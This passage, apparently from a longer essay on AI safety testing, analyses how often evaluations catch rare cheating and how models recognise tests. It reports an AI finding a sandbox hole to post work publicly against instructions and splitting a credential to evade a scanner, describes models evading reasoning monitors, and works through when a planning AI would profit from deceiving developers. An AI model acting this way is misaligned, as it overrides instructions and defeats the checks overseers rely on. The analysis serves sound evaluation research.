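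Developers can also pool the results of several tests. Suppose they test the model on 300 tasks at the start of the slower run and again every 1,000 steps. By step 5,000 they have completed six tests, totaling 1,800 tasks, and there is a 92% chance that they have seen the model cheat at least once, even though its cheating rate has never risen above 0.2%. A single case is hard to interpret, however. If the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of honest attempts, it will also produce about nine false alarms, so somebody has to read the flagged transcripts.

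Monitoring the training attempts avoids much of this work. If a model makes 1,000 attempts at every step, a behaviour with a rate of 0.1% occurs about once per step, and three steps are enough to detect it at least once with 95% probability. This is probably the strongest practical argument for tracking flags at every step, as OpenAI does. Monitoring detects only behaviour that occurs on training tasks and that the monitor recognises, so behaviour that depends on a trigger absent from training would produce no flags.

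The assumption of independence can also fail. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 includes a test of whether the model can intentionally take an action very rarely. A model that could limit its cheating to one task in 10,000 would go undetected in a 3,000-task test about 74% of the time.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness, the rate at which a model's reasoning shows that it thinks it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental reinforcement-learning run at OpenAI. These are among the few public figures on how a safety-relevant behaviour changed within a frontier company's training run. But the start and end figures alone don't show how fast the rate changed. A steady rise of about 0.2 percentage points per checkpoint over,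 say, 100 checkpoints would fit them, and so would a single jump between two neighbouring checkpoints.

Awareness at this level needn't by itself ruin a test. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised no tests, a developer would need about 300 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it cheat at least once. If it recognises 20.6% of tests at random, the measured rate falls to 0.79% and the developer needs about 376 tasks. If it recognises 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.05% and the developer needs about 6,000. If it recognises every test, no number of tasks will reveal the cheating.

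However, models probably recognise some kinds of test more readily than others. A task that tempts a model to do something terrible may well look more artificial than an ordinary coding problem, so the model could recognise exactly the tests that matter most. It could also recognise a test without writing that down. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, "including silently", and quotes OpenAI's finding that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs of awareness. OpenAI also found that in some tests the newer model was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

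Schoen, of Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, write that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. This awareness doesn't always make a model look better. OpenAI was surprised to find that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test and what it rewards) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

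This makes it harder to use a series of tests to measure how fast a model's behaviour changes. If a model gets better at recognising tests while its real behaviour stays the same, its measured behaviour will still change, in either direction. A developer who tracks test recognition and measured behaviour at the same checkpoints can at least see whether they change together. OpenAI's September guidelines accordingly recommend tracking whether models recognise tests.

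### Failures that appear only in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI had given some employees limited, monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on submitting, but this one spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, found one and submitted its work.

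In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use a credential. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together when the program ran. It wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

OpenAI doesn't say when in training the model became willing to do such things, and there may have been no such moment. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long stretches of work, and that training this skill kept the model aligned for longer. So part of the change in behavior may have come from longer tasks rather than from a change in the weights. A test that stopped after half an hour could not have recorded an escape that took an hour to find. Hubinger's plan for inspecting a model throughout training would also miss such behavior if the inspections used only short tasks.

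OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The replays weren't exact, so the model did not always attempt the same thing again.

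### Raising the stakes slowly

OpenAI takes this experience as support for iterative deployment, in which a company gives a model limited access, watches what happens and then widens the access. Testing can still be useful even if capabilities arrive in jumps, because developers decide how much depends on the model. They can gradually increase the amount of work it does without close supervision, so a surprise at any stage should do only slightly more harm than one at the stage before.

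Hubinger's formula for a model that fails at random shows roughly how small the increments need to be. If no use has failed so far and each stage doubles the total number of uses, the chance of at least one failure in the next stage is about 50%, however many stages came before. If each stage adds only 10% to the total, the chance is about 9%. The formula starts from the pessimistic assumption that every failure rate is equally likely, but it shows why doubling access after each clean period is less cautious than it sounds.

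Raising the stakes in small increments offers some protection even against a planner that waits. In the earlier example, successful deception was worth 1 and getting caught was worth −9, so a planner with an 85% chance of success stayed honest. If the developers raise the value of success to 1.5, the planner still stays honest, but at 1.6 its expected gain from deception is 0.85 × 1.6 − 0.15 × 9 = +0.01, so it deceives them. If they had gone straight from 1 to 100, its first deception would have been worth 100. But the first attempt at 1.6 has an 85% chance of success, so the developers may not learn of it before they raise the stakes again. And a planner that expects the stakes to keep rising has a reason to stay honest at 1.6 and wait for 100.

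Developers could instead limit how far the model departs from a version they already trust, allowing a slightly larger KL divergence at each stage. This guards reasonably well against random drift but poorly against changes concentrated in a rare situation, for the reason given earlier about rare prompts.

*OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a post on the blog thezvi, objects that a company that uses iteration to patch one marginal problem after another is "sitting on a time bomb".
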